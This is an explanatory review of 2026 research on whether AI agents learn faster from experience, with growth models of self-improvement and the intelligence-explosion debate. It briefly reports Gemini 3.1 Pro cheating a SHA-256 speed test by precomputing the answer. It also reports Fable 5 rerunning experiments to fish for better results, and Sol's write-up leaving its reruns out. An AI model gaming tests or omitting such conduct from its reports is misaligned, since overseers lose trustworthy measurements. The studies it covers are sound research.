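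The series also compares different learners. OpenAI produced new weights for GPT-6 Astra, which did not become quicker than GPT-5.6 Sol by playing the games that Sol had played. The standard harness keeps Astra's notes only until a game ends, so they do not help it with the next one. As far as this test can show, Astra would learn its fiftieth game no faster than its first. An experimenter could look for acceleration by letting one agent keep its notes through all the games, in a random order, and comparing its progress with that of a copy that starts each game without notes.

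## Do AI agents learn faster as they gain experience?

In 2026, several research groups compared agents that kept their experience from task to task with copies that started each task afresh. The tasks included searching databases, forecasting sales and building prediction models. These experiments left the models' weights fixed, so agents could keep what they learned only as text or files.

The simplest way for an agent to keep its experience is to leave the whole record of earlier tasks in the model's input. An agent can also write notes for itself, or a separate program can store facts and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to the next task. Some agents keep skill files, which are written guides to particular kinds of jobs, and open them when needed. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early system that kept a written memory of its attempts at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant.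 This memory raised its score on new tasks by 13 points.

### Why rising scores are not enough

An agent's scores can rise over a series of tasks even if it learns nothing, because the later tasks may be easier or the agent may get several tries at the same ones. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 165 questions three times, and the share solved at least once rose from 56 to 68 to 75 per cent. An agent that learned nothing but had an even chance of solving each question on each try would see its share rise from 50 to 75 to 88 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for repeated attempts.

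Comparing two kinds of run avoids these problems. In a stateful run, the agent keeps its experience from earlier tasks, while in a stateless run, the experimenters reset it before each task. Both runs use the same model on the same tasks, so a hard task is hard for both, and any consistent difference between their scores comes from experience.

If learning kept speeding up, the stateful agent's lead should keep growing as the series went on, at least until the tasks left no room for improvement.

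### A database with confusing labels

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using tasks from six domains: fixing software bugs, monitoring radio signals, estimating survival from a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The tasks within each domain share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. In poker, for example, one opponent calls every bet.

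The database task consists of 40 questions about product reviews. The agent doesn't know how the database is organised, and the column names are cryptic. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments, and some columns are decoys. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

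reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

One question is how many electronics purchases were verified. An agent that already knows where to find electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases needs only one query, so it earns 0.93. A new agent has to find this out first, so it needs two or three queries and earns 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20, the database changes. For example, a column of updated electronics prices appears, but the old price column stays. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can still run its usual query, but it gets outdated prices.

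To compare agents across domains, Asawa and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement experience delivered:

normalised gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

The rewards are averages over all the tasks in a domain. On the database questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in the company's Claude Code harness, scored 0.205 without experience and 0.551 with it. The maximum is 1, so the gain is 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 43.6 per cent.

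Each agent is compared with itself, so a high gain doesn't mean that an agent is good at the work. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2 per cent across the six domains, but its rewards were only slightly better than those of GPT-5.4 with no experience. In some domains, an agent also can't gain 100 per cent. In the database task, that would require answering every question, including the first, without looking at the database.

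### Simple records and purpose-built memories

The best overall gain was 25.4 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with the simplest method, which was to keep the whole record in its input. Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the widest range of methods:

| What GPT-5.4 used | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | 20.2% | $18.30 |
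| Codex, a coding harness that condenses long records | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Only Mem0 matched the whole record, but it earned lower rewards overall. A likely reason is that an agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. If a note leaves out a detail or draws the wrong conclusion, the agent can't go back to the evidence. GPT-6 Astra also did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when its software kept its reasoning as well as its notes.

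A whole record isn't always best, though. On the database questions, Claude Code and Mem0 both beat every agent that used one. A whole record also grows with every task, so an agent that works for months would eventually have to condense it.

The agents often failed to learn from the experience they had kept. Some held on to early mistakes about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the sales task, by contrast, an agent overreacted to its latest result. It decided it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, so it forecast flat sales for five years. A round later it decided it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year. In the disease task, an agent ignored relevant evidence from earlier studies and gave the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups of patients.

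Experience hurt performance most in poker. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started every hand afresh. The opponent's style changed several times during the series, so lessons about one style could make the model play worse against the next.

These results show that agents can learn from experience but often do it badly. They are less informative about the newest models, because the strongest ones tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from early 2026. The database task also rewards knowledge of a single database. An agent could learn a more general lesson, such as checking units before comparing prices, but the benchmark never tests that lesson on an unrelated database.

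### A head start in research

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps agents do machine-learning research. In each task, an agent had half an hour to build a model that predicted, for example, traffic or electricity use. It could write code, run experiments and submit as many solutions as it liked before choosing a final one. The researchers scored every solution on hidden data after the run. They used nine families of three to five related tasks, and gave the datasets neutral names so that agents would not recognise them.

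They measured speed by averaging the score of the best solution so far over the half hour. The score counts as zero until the agent has a working solution. If two runs each produce a single solution worth 80 points, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15, the first averages 64 points and the second 40, although their final results are identical.

By this measure, all five agents did better with experience:

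| Agent | Minutes to first working solution, with and without experience | Gain in speed score | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 and 18.7 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 and 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 and 8.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 and 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The two largest gains are convincing. The others are less certain, because Qin and colleagues ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated one comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in speed varied by as much as 7.1 points.

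Experience helped the agents mostly early in the half hour. A quarter of the way through, the agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points. Their lead fell to 15.7 points at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. The early lead was so large partly because many of the fresh agents had no working solution yet and so scored zero.

Experience did not help any agent improve faster once it had a first solution. Qin and colleagues measured the progress after that point by subtracting the first solution's score in each run. On this measure, all five agents did slightly worse with experience than without. Some had less room to improve because they started from a better solution, but this doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first solutions were slightly worse with experience. The agents had learned to get started quickly, often by reusing code, but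 had not become better at research in general.

A head start can still be valuable. In one forecasting task, Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the data had the same structure as the previous task's. It reused its code, adjusted it to the new data, and dropped one component that no longer worked well. Its first solution was better than the last one produced by an agent without that experience. When time is short, an agent like this could do much more useful work than one that starts over each time.

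### Did the lead keep growing?

Of Qin and colleagues' results, those from the three families of synthetic tasks come closest to acceleration. Each family used a single table of 6,000 rows and 150 columns, but every task had a different rule for the agent to predict. In one family, the same column always determined which of two formulas applied, but the formulas could change. The researchers report that experience helped more on later tasks in the series. For every agent except Sonnet 4.6, the average lead was larger on each later task than on the first.

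This is weak evidence that learning kept speeding up. Neither run has any experience on the first task, so the lead there should be close to zero, and it would be larger on every later task even if it jumped to ten points on the second and stayed there. The lead would have to keep rising from the second task through the fifth to show acceleration. Even then, five tasks would be too few to show whether the rise continued.

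Qin and colleagues also tried somewhat longer series with GPT-5.4, giving it two, four or six earlier tasks before the same weather-forecasting problem. Its first solution was better than a fresh agent's by 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points respectively. The benefit seemed to level off after about four tasks, much as the species-naming program stopped improving at 150 photographs, but each figure comes from a single run. After six tasks, the agent also scored 31 points worse on the measure of speed, so a longer history may have slowed it down.

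The series in *Continual Learning Bench* are longer. With the whole record in its input, Sonnet 4.6 got better at forecasting sales by the third year of the series and then held steady. In the radio task, it improved more gradually over 90 scans. But that task was designed to reveal more of the transmitters in later stages, so an agent could improve steadily just by adding each new one to its list.

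A good test of acceleration would need a long series of tasks, and the experimenters would need to know what the tasks have in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) criticise many earlier tests for paying too little attention to how their tasks are related, so they built controlled series of tasks in coding, research and reasoning. *ContinualSkillBench* has longer series, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in order generally helped, but the size of the benefit varied widely by model and domain. The subtasks get harder as they go, so raw scores alone would be misleading. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent has to pass each level of simulated office work before it can try the next, and current harnesses still have difficulty learning across the levels.

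### When memory makes an agent worse

Giving an agent a memory can lower its scores. Li, Bai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 301 questions that required several steps of reasoning and the use of tools. It answered 48.2 per cent correctly without memory, but only 41.9 to 47.5 per cent when using any of five existing memory systems. The researchers had adapted most of these systems themselves, so the original designers might have got better results.

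The researchers' own system, XferAgent, raised the score to 52.2 per cent, 12 more correct answers than with no memory. It records how well agents did on tasks when they used each stored lesson, and gives priority to lessons with a good record. When the researchers removed this priority, the score fell to 48.2 per cent, the same as Luna's score without memory. This suggests that the choice of lessons matters at least as much as having them, although a difference of 12 questions could be partly due to chance.

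It also matters where an agent applies a lesson. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on repairing code over 12 rounds, with several recurring kinds of problem. It kept the lessons the same and changed only which kinds of problem could trigger them. This alone determined whether a lesson that helped with its own kind of problem improved or harmed the agent's overall performance.

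### What makes a lesson useful?

General principles tend to carry over better than tactics that suited one task. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on research and engineering tasks. After a task, each model wrote a short file on what had worked, what had failed and what might apply elsewhere. It then tried 19 new tasks, each with the file from a related task. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the average change ranged from a rise of 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a fall of 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

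DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about good working habits, such as checking the constraints, verifying each result, and going back to an earlier version if a change makes things worse. Thirteen of its 57 attempts scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose tasks on which the models' first scores left room to improve, then used those same scores for comparison. If some of those scores were low by bad luck, new attempts would tend to do better even without lessons.

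Claude Opus 4.7 took a narrower tactic from its earlier task. It had learned to save the results of calculations to avoid repeating them. It then spent six rounds trying to apply this tactic to a new task that involved comparing strings of text. But almost every comparison was new, so there was little to reuse and saving the results only added work.

An agent's scores can rise with experience because it has learned to exploit the test, without getting better at the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, learned a lesson that helped it cheat when its task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a digital fingerprint of a file. It did the calculation during the untimed warm-up, stored the answer and returned it when the timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation itself was no faster.

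A useful lesson often describes what to look for but leaves the details open. In one of Qin and colleagues' trials, an agent had notes from earlier forecasting tasks, with advice to look for a repeating pattern. It found that the strongest pattern in the new data repeated about every 288 readings instead of every 96, so it kept the idea but changed the number. Its first solution had less than half the error of one by an agent with unrelated notes. Wu and colleagues saw the same thing on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent did better after learning that a direction could change.

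Another trial shows how a specific note can narrow an agent's search. Sonnet 4.6 read in its notes that a certain kind of model had given the best known result on what looked like the same data. It built a model of that kind within about nine minutes, while an agent with unrelated notes took 21 minutes. But the second agent explored more widely and ended with a more accurate model. The first agent was like the learner who has seen only bags of one colour and is then given a mixed one.

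A general principle can also do harm if the agent applies it too strongly. Claude Opus 5 once spent a whole task on a large experiment and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes and improve it afterwards. Opus 5 did not miss another deadline, but on a later task it became so cautious that it produced only two solutions, compared with eight from a fresh copy, and its final result was worse. The computer was also busy with other work, which may explain part of the difference. A better rule would also have covered how to use the 27 minutes left after the first submission.

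Comparing an agent that has notes from earlier tasks with one that has none can't show that the agent learned anything specific from those tasks. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents notes from related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks, or no notes. Related notes raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points, and unrelated notes raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Perhaps both sets contained similar advice about how to run experiments, or having any notes led the agents to work more carefully. The experiment covered only four tasks, so the agents without notes may also have scored low by chance.

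### Training a model to learn from experience

Models may handle experience badly because developers have mostly trained them to solve one task at a time. In *MetaExp*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use experience better. They generated 1,000 families of five tasks each. In half the families, the tools stayed the same while the problems changed. In the other half, the underlying procedure stayed the same while the subject, tools and data changed. An agent could therefore reuse something from earlier tasks but never just repeat an old solution.

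A stronger model, GLM-5.2, worked through the families, writing or revising its skill files after it received feedback on each task. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.5, an openly available model, on nearly 5,000 records of this work to teach it both to write useful files and to use them. They then discarded the files. In this form of meta-learning, the outer loop changes the model's weights and the inner loop changes only its files.

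To test the trained model, they gave it 40 spreadsheet tasks, starting with no skill files. At several points they froze the files it had written and measured its success on 350 other spreadsheet tasks:

| Practice tasks completed | Trained to use experience | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 67.3% |
| 10 | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 67.0% |
| 40 | 73.5% | 66.7% |

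The trained model started out less skilled than the original but learned much more from practice, while the original got slightly worse. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's ability to learn from experience separately from its skill, as in the DiscoRL experiments.

The benefit also extended to tasks unlike those in the training. When the researchers removed all the training material on software, finance and web services, the model still gained 9.3 points from practice on spreadsheets. On a test of office automation, the fully trained model's success rate rose from 14.5 to 29.3 per cent, about twice the original model's gain. On long professional tasks, the average gain was only 1.8 points, and the model got worse at investment banking, partly because it applied some of its lessons too widely.

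The trained model opened one of its files in about 80 per cent of the spreadsheet tests, and the original model in only 14 per cent. In its notes on looking up values on another sheet, the original model gave a recipe with several versions of a formula. The trained model listed things that could go wrong, such as hidden spaces or a reference to the wrong sheet, and how to fix and check each one. The trained model's notes are closer to the general principles that helped DeepSeek.

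The trained model's learning slowed with practice. Its success rate rose by about 0.8 points per task over the first ten practice tasks, but by only 0.02 points per task over the next thirty. Higher scores were possible, since GLM-5.2 solved more than 88 per cent of the test. Perhaps the model had already found most of the lessons it could. Its weights were also fixed during practice, so it could improve its notes about spreadsheets but not the way it learned from each task.

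### Do stronger agents gain less?

Stronger agents often gain less from experience. In Qin and colleagues' study, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final scores without experience, and both did slightly worse with it. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score without experience and gained the most. GLM-5.2 improved by at most 1.3 points on the spreadsheet test.

Opus 5 gained less from experience than Sonnet 4.6 partly because it had less room to improve, but this may not explain the whole difference. Sonnet scored 70.3 points without experience and gained 7.6 with it, about a quarter of the distance to 100. Opus started at 79.9 and gained nothing, though it had about 20 points left. Its limit may have been well below 100, because some of the data contained unpredictable noise. Sonnet's experience may also have taught it things that Opus could work out within half an hour. Even with experience, Sonnet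 scored 77.9, slightly below Opus's score without it.

Li, Yang and colleagues found something similar within single tasks. They stopped each agent about halfway through, kept its current solution, and erased everything else it had learned. They then compared its next solution with that of a copy that still had its memory. Memory improved the next solution by 0.145 points for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models, but by only 0.036 for Opus 4.7, the strongest.

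However, when the same models carried lessons from one task to another, their starting scores did not reliably predict how much they would gain. GPT-5.5, among the strongest, improved by 0.063, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly as strong overall, got slightly worse.

The difficulty of the test probably also matters. Experience gave GLM-5.2 almost no benefit on spreadsheet tasks, most of which it could already handle, but did help it on the harder automation tasks. A strong agent can quickly rediscover most of what it learns from a short, easy task, so experience helps it little. On longer and harder work, it might gain more than a weak agent because it could recognise patterns that the weak agent would miss. Comparing generations of models fairly would therefore require tasks that leave even the newest model plenty to learn.

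## When would faster learning compound, and is it doing so?

When an agent's old notes help it write better new ones, its learning compounds on a small scale, because one gain in learning speed helps produce the next. Growth can slow down, hold steady or explode, depending on how strong this feedback is.

### A growth model with one important number

Let A stand for a system's capability, such as how fast it can learn or do research. In the simplest model, A grows at the rate

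dA/dt = c × A^p

Here c only sets the unit of time. The exponent p measures how much a system's existing capability speeds up its next gains. If c is 1 and A starts at 1, the model gives these results:

| p | A at time 0.9 | Time for the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.00, 2.00, 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 |

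With p at 0, existing capability doesn't affect the rate of growth, so A grows in a straight line. With p at 0.5, each gain helps produce the next, so the system is compounding, but every doubling takes longer than the one before. With p at 1, growth is exponential, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. With p at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so A becomes infinite at time 1.

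An intelligence explosion in the strict sense needs p to be above 1, which is a much stronger claim than compounding. Early measurements would help little in determining whether p is above 1, because different values of p give similar values of A at first. At time 0.25, A is 1.27 if p is 0.5, 1.28 if p is 1, and 1.33 if p is 2.

The value of p depends on how much faster a more capable system works and on how much harder its next improvement is to find. Suppose a system that is twice as capable does research twice as fast. If every doubling of capability takes the same amount of research, p is 2. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra speed just offsets the extra work, and p is 1. If each takes four times as much, p is 0.

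A discovery that leads to many others raises p, and a stock of abstract patterns would too if it made further patterns easier to find. Running out of easy improvements lowers p, as does anything the system can't speed up, such as building a chip factory.

The model breaks down well before capability reaches infinity because p can't stay constant. Suppose p is 2 and one unit of time is ten years. Capability would then grow from 10,000 to 100,000 in about eight hours, but training a large AI model takes weeks. Once the slowest step limits the pace, extra capability stops helping and p falls.

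Capability also has no natural unit. Exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale, so a claim that progress is linear or accelerating means little until we know how capability is measured.

### Two routes

A single system seems to have limited room to learn faster and faster from its own experience as long as its learning method stays the same. Baxter's bound has a floor, and error falls more and more slowly as training data grow. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, experienced agents got a head start but improved no faster than fresh ones.

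AI systems could also design better learners. A new design or training method can reduce the minimum that learning requires, so this route has more room for improvement. But each round takes longer, because someone has to train and test the new model before it can contribute.

The second route doesn't require a machine that learns quickly, because a highly skilled model that never learned from experience could still help design a successor that learned twice as fast. Quick learning should help a machine researcher, though, since research keeps producing problems nobody has seen before.

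### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for the second route in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design an even better one. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

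His premises imply that machines would take over the design work and do it better than people, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because p could still be below 1.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned a different assumption in a parody, *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined a general theory of "betterness" for improving everything, including itself. The idea sounds silly because the things we want to improve have so little in common. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is a similar label for many different abilities, and that people mostly improve them through many small, specific innovations.

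The failure of memory training to improve people's reasoning fits Hanson's view, and so does Frieder's finding that no single trick explained a leading ARC system. DiscoRL counts against it, since one better learning rule helped agents learn many different games. A more direct reply to Hanson is that an explosion needs machines that are good at one activity, designing learners, and learners that are useful for many things, rather than a skill that improves everything.

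In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much extra ability a mind gains, and can use for further improvement, when it puts effort into improving itself. He looked to human evolution for evidence. Our ancestors' brains grew several times larger over a few million years, and further gains in ability did not seem to take natural selection longer and longer. He inferred that better brain designs had not yet run into steeply diminishing returns.

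That is reasonable evidence that modest changes in design can bring large gains, but weak evidence about how hard such changes would be to design, because apes did not design their offspring's brains.

Chollet argued against such compounding in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He claimed that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He also argued that most human ability lies in culture and tools, so one superhuman brain on its own would achieve little. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, yet progress has, in his view, been roughly linear while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

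Yudkowsky replied that the theorem averages over every possible world, and in the actual one people outdo chimpanzees at almost every mental task. He accepted that a person needs a culture, but argued that the brain matters too, because a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't become an engineer. People have done all of science with the same kind of brain, so the history of science may be a poor guide to what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

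Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on the first two points. Language models have further weakened Chollet's second point, because a new model starts out with much of what people have written down. The third point is still open. Chollet's straight line depends on how one counts discoveries, but Yudkowsky's answer only removes a reason to think p is low, and gives no reason to think it is above 1.

### Returns to software research

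The research organisation Forethought has tried to use data to estimate the returns to research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden asked what would happen if AI fully automated research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. They defined r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and considered values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

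If research speeds up in step with the software, r translates into the growth model as

p = 2 − 1/r

An r of 1.2 makes p about 1.17, slightly above the threshold for an explosion. The lowest r makes p −0.5, so progress would slow down even in absolute terms, and the highest makes it 1.72. This range extends well to both sides of the threshold, so it can't settle the argument. Davidson and Houlden guessed that such an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of producing more than ten.

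The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and large experiments need scarce computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If it doubles and computing power doesn't, the pace rises only 1.46 times. To double the pace, labour would have to grow about three and a half times.

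Whether computing power grows along with labour can decide whether growth explodes. Suppose r is 1.2 when the two grow together, which makes p 1.17. If computing power stays fixed and only labour grows with A, p falls to 0.72. For p to rise above 1 again, r would have to exceed about 1.8.

Better researchers can partly get around the shortage of computing power by choosing more informative experiments, running them at a smaller scale, and catching mistakes before they waste a week of computing. But the formula may also overstate what extra labour can do, because it lets labour replace computing power without limit. If some discoveries only show up in very large training runs, extra labour would eventually add almost nothing.

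### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-improvement on a small scale. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent reads a record of its failures, decides on a change, and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works.

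After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, which used several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents had given themselves finer tools for editing files and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them.

A higher score shows more skill, but not necessarily a better ability to improve. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, always wrote the changes. That version ended with lower scores. This kind of test can reveal compounding, and the result suggests that earlier improvements helped produce later ones.

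The feedback had narrow limits, though. The underlying language model never changed, so the agents could improve only the harness around it. The designers also fixed the procedure for choosing and testing agents. And the method depends on the agents' task requiring the same skill as improving them, which in this case was programming. An agent that got better at grading essays would not become better at rewriting itself.

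*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed that last limit by letting the agents edit the part of the program that makes the edits. The agents added a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had worked. These additions also helped in other subjects, and they accumulated over successive runs. So the system got better at improving itself, which simple self-editing does not establish. The language model's weights stayed fixed here too, and people still chose the tasks and the scoring. A few runs can't show how long the gains would continue.

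### Can AI do AI research?

To improve the model itself, agents would have to do the work of AI researchers. They are already good at research with a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already defined each failure and made it measurable, which is often the hard part.

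The agents did much worse when they had to come up with a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Their goal was to match a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from older methods Sol already had access to. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5's share at 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

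Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time automation is supposed to save.

Fable 5 still failed when the researchers gave it the text of the original paper, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently been trained on the paper, partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, but it did not match the original either. This test covers only one innovation, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at others. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

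*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split between engineering and research. Agents had six days to work on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues looked for new methods in the best solution from each of seven models on each of 36 tasks. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified as novel, and the rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques.

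A field can still make a lot of progress with known techniques. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* distinguishes easy improvements from deep ones, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep contribution, a new training algorithm called Muon, came from original human research in 2024 and cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Four recent records in the contest had some help from AI. Separately, an AI method made a piece of code used in the protein-modelling program AlphaFold run more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Expert programmers judged that the AI's version used a strategy similar to the best human ones but executed it better.

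If AI mostly finds the easy improvements, research could speed up sharply and then slow down as they run out. In the growth model, p would start high and fall. For p to stay high, AI would also have to make discoveries like Muon that give later researchers something new to build on.

In late November, the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute described agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also warned that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

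### The pace of a whole field

AI has been improving quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by early 2026.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it had been dropping about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as faster than for any other transformative technology. For example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

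Neither trend isolates the effect of AI improving itself. Over the same years, companies bought far more chips, hired more researchers and gathered more data. The price of a given score also falls when chips get cheaper, when competitors cut their margins, or when a company trains a small model on a large one's answers. All of that could happen even if AI contributed nothing to research. Both trends also measure skill rather than learning speed, and they compare different models instead of following one learner.

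A steady 13-fold annual fall in cost isn't acceleration, because the cost keeps halving at the same rate, about every 3.2 months. To find AI's effect on its own development, researchers have to look for a change in that rate and then rule out other causes.

### Is AI already speeding up one company?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, attempted this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team looked at data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80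 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is a rough estimate, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased models make continuing acceleration clear.

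Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to protect trade secrets, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too. METR also says that much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

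Tadepalli accepts that research has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from the power used to train its main models. Counting that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The distinction matters for compounding even if the company wanted the extra chips only because AI had given it more experiments worth running. Anthropic can cheaply copy a model that does research, but it has to pay for every additional chip and wait for someone to make it.

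In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a twofold speed-up from labour alone rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop progress almost immediately, though a shortage could still stop it later. He considers an explosion more likely than he did before, but "far from inevitable".

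His inference about the second stage depends on whether Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew along with its AI labour. If it did, as Tadepalli suspects, the company has not yet tested what happens when only the labour grows.

Even if METR's estimate is right, the doubling in pace could be a one-time increase. Anthropic might stay at twice the old pace for years, as the species-naming program stayed at 150 photographs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Repeating METR's assessment after each new generation of models would help to test whether the acceleration compounds, especially if the assessment recorded how much computing power went into experiments.

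### What forecasters make of it

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to move its predictions much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the use of AI has by itself made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

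Several methods point to similar dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, keeping only versions that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
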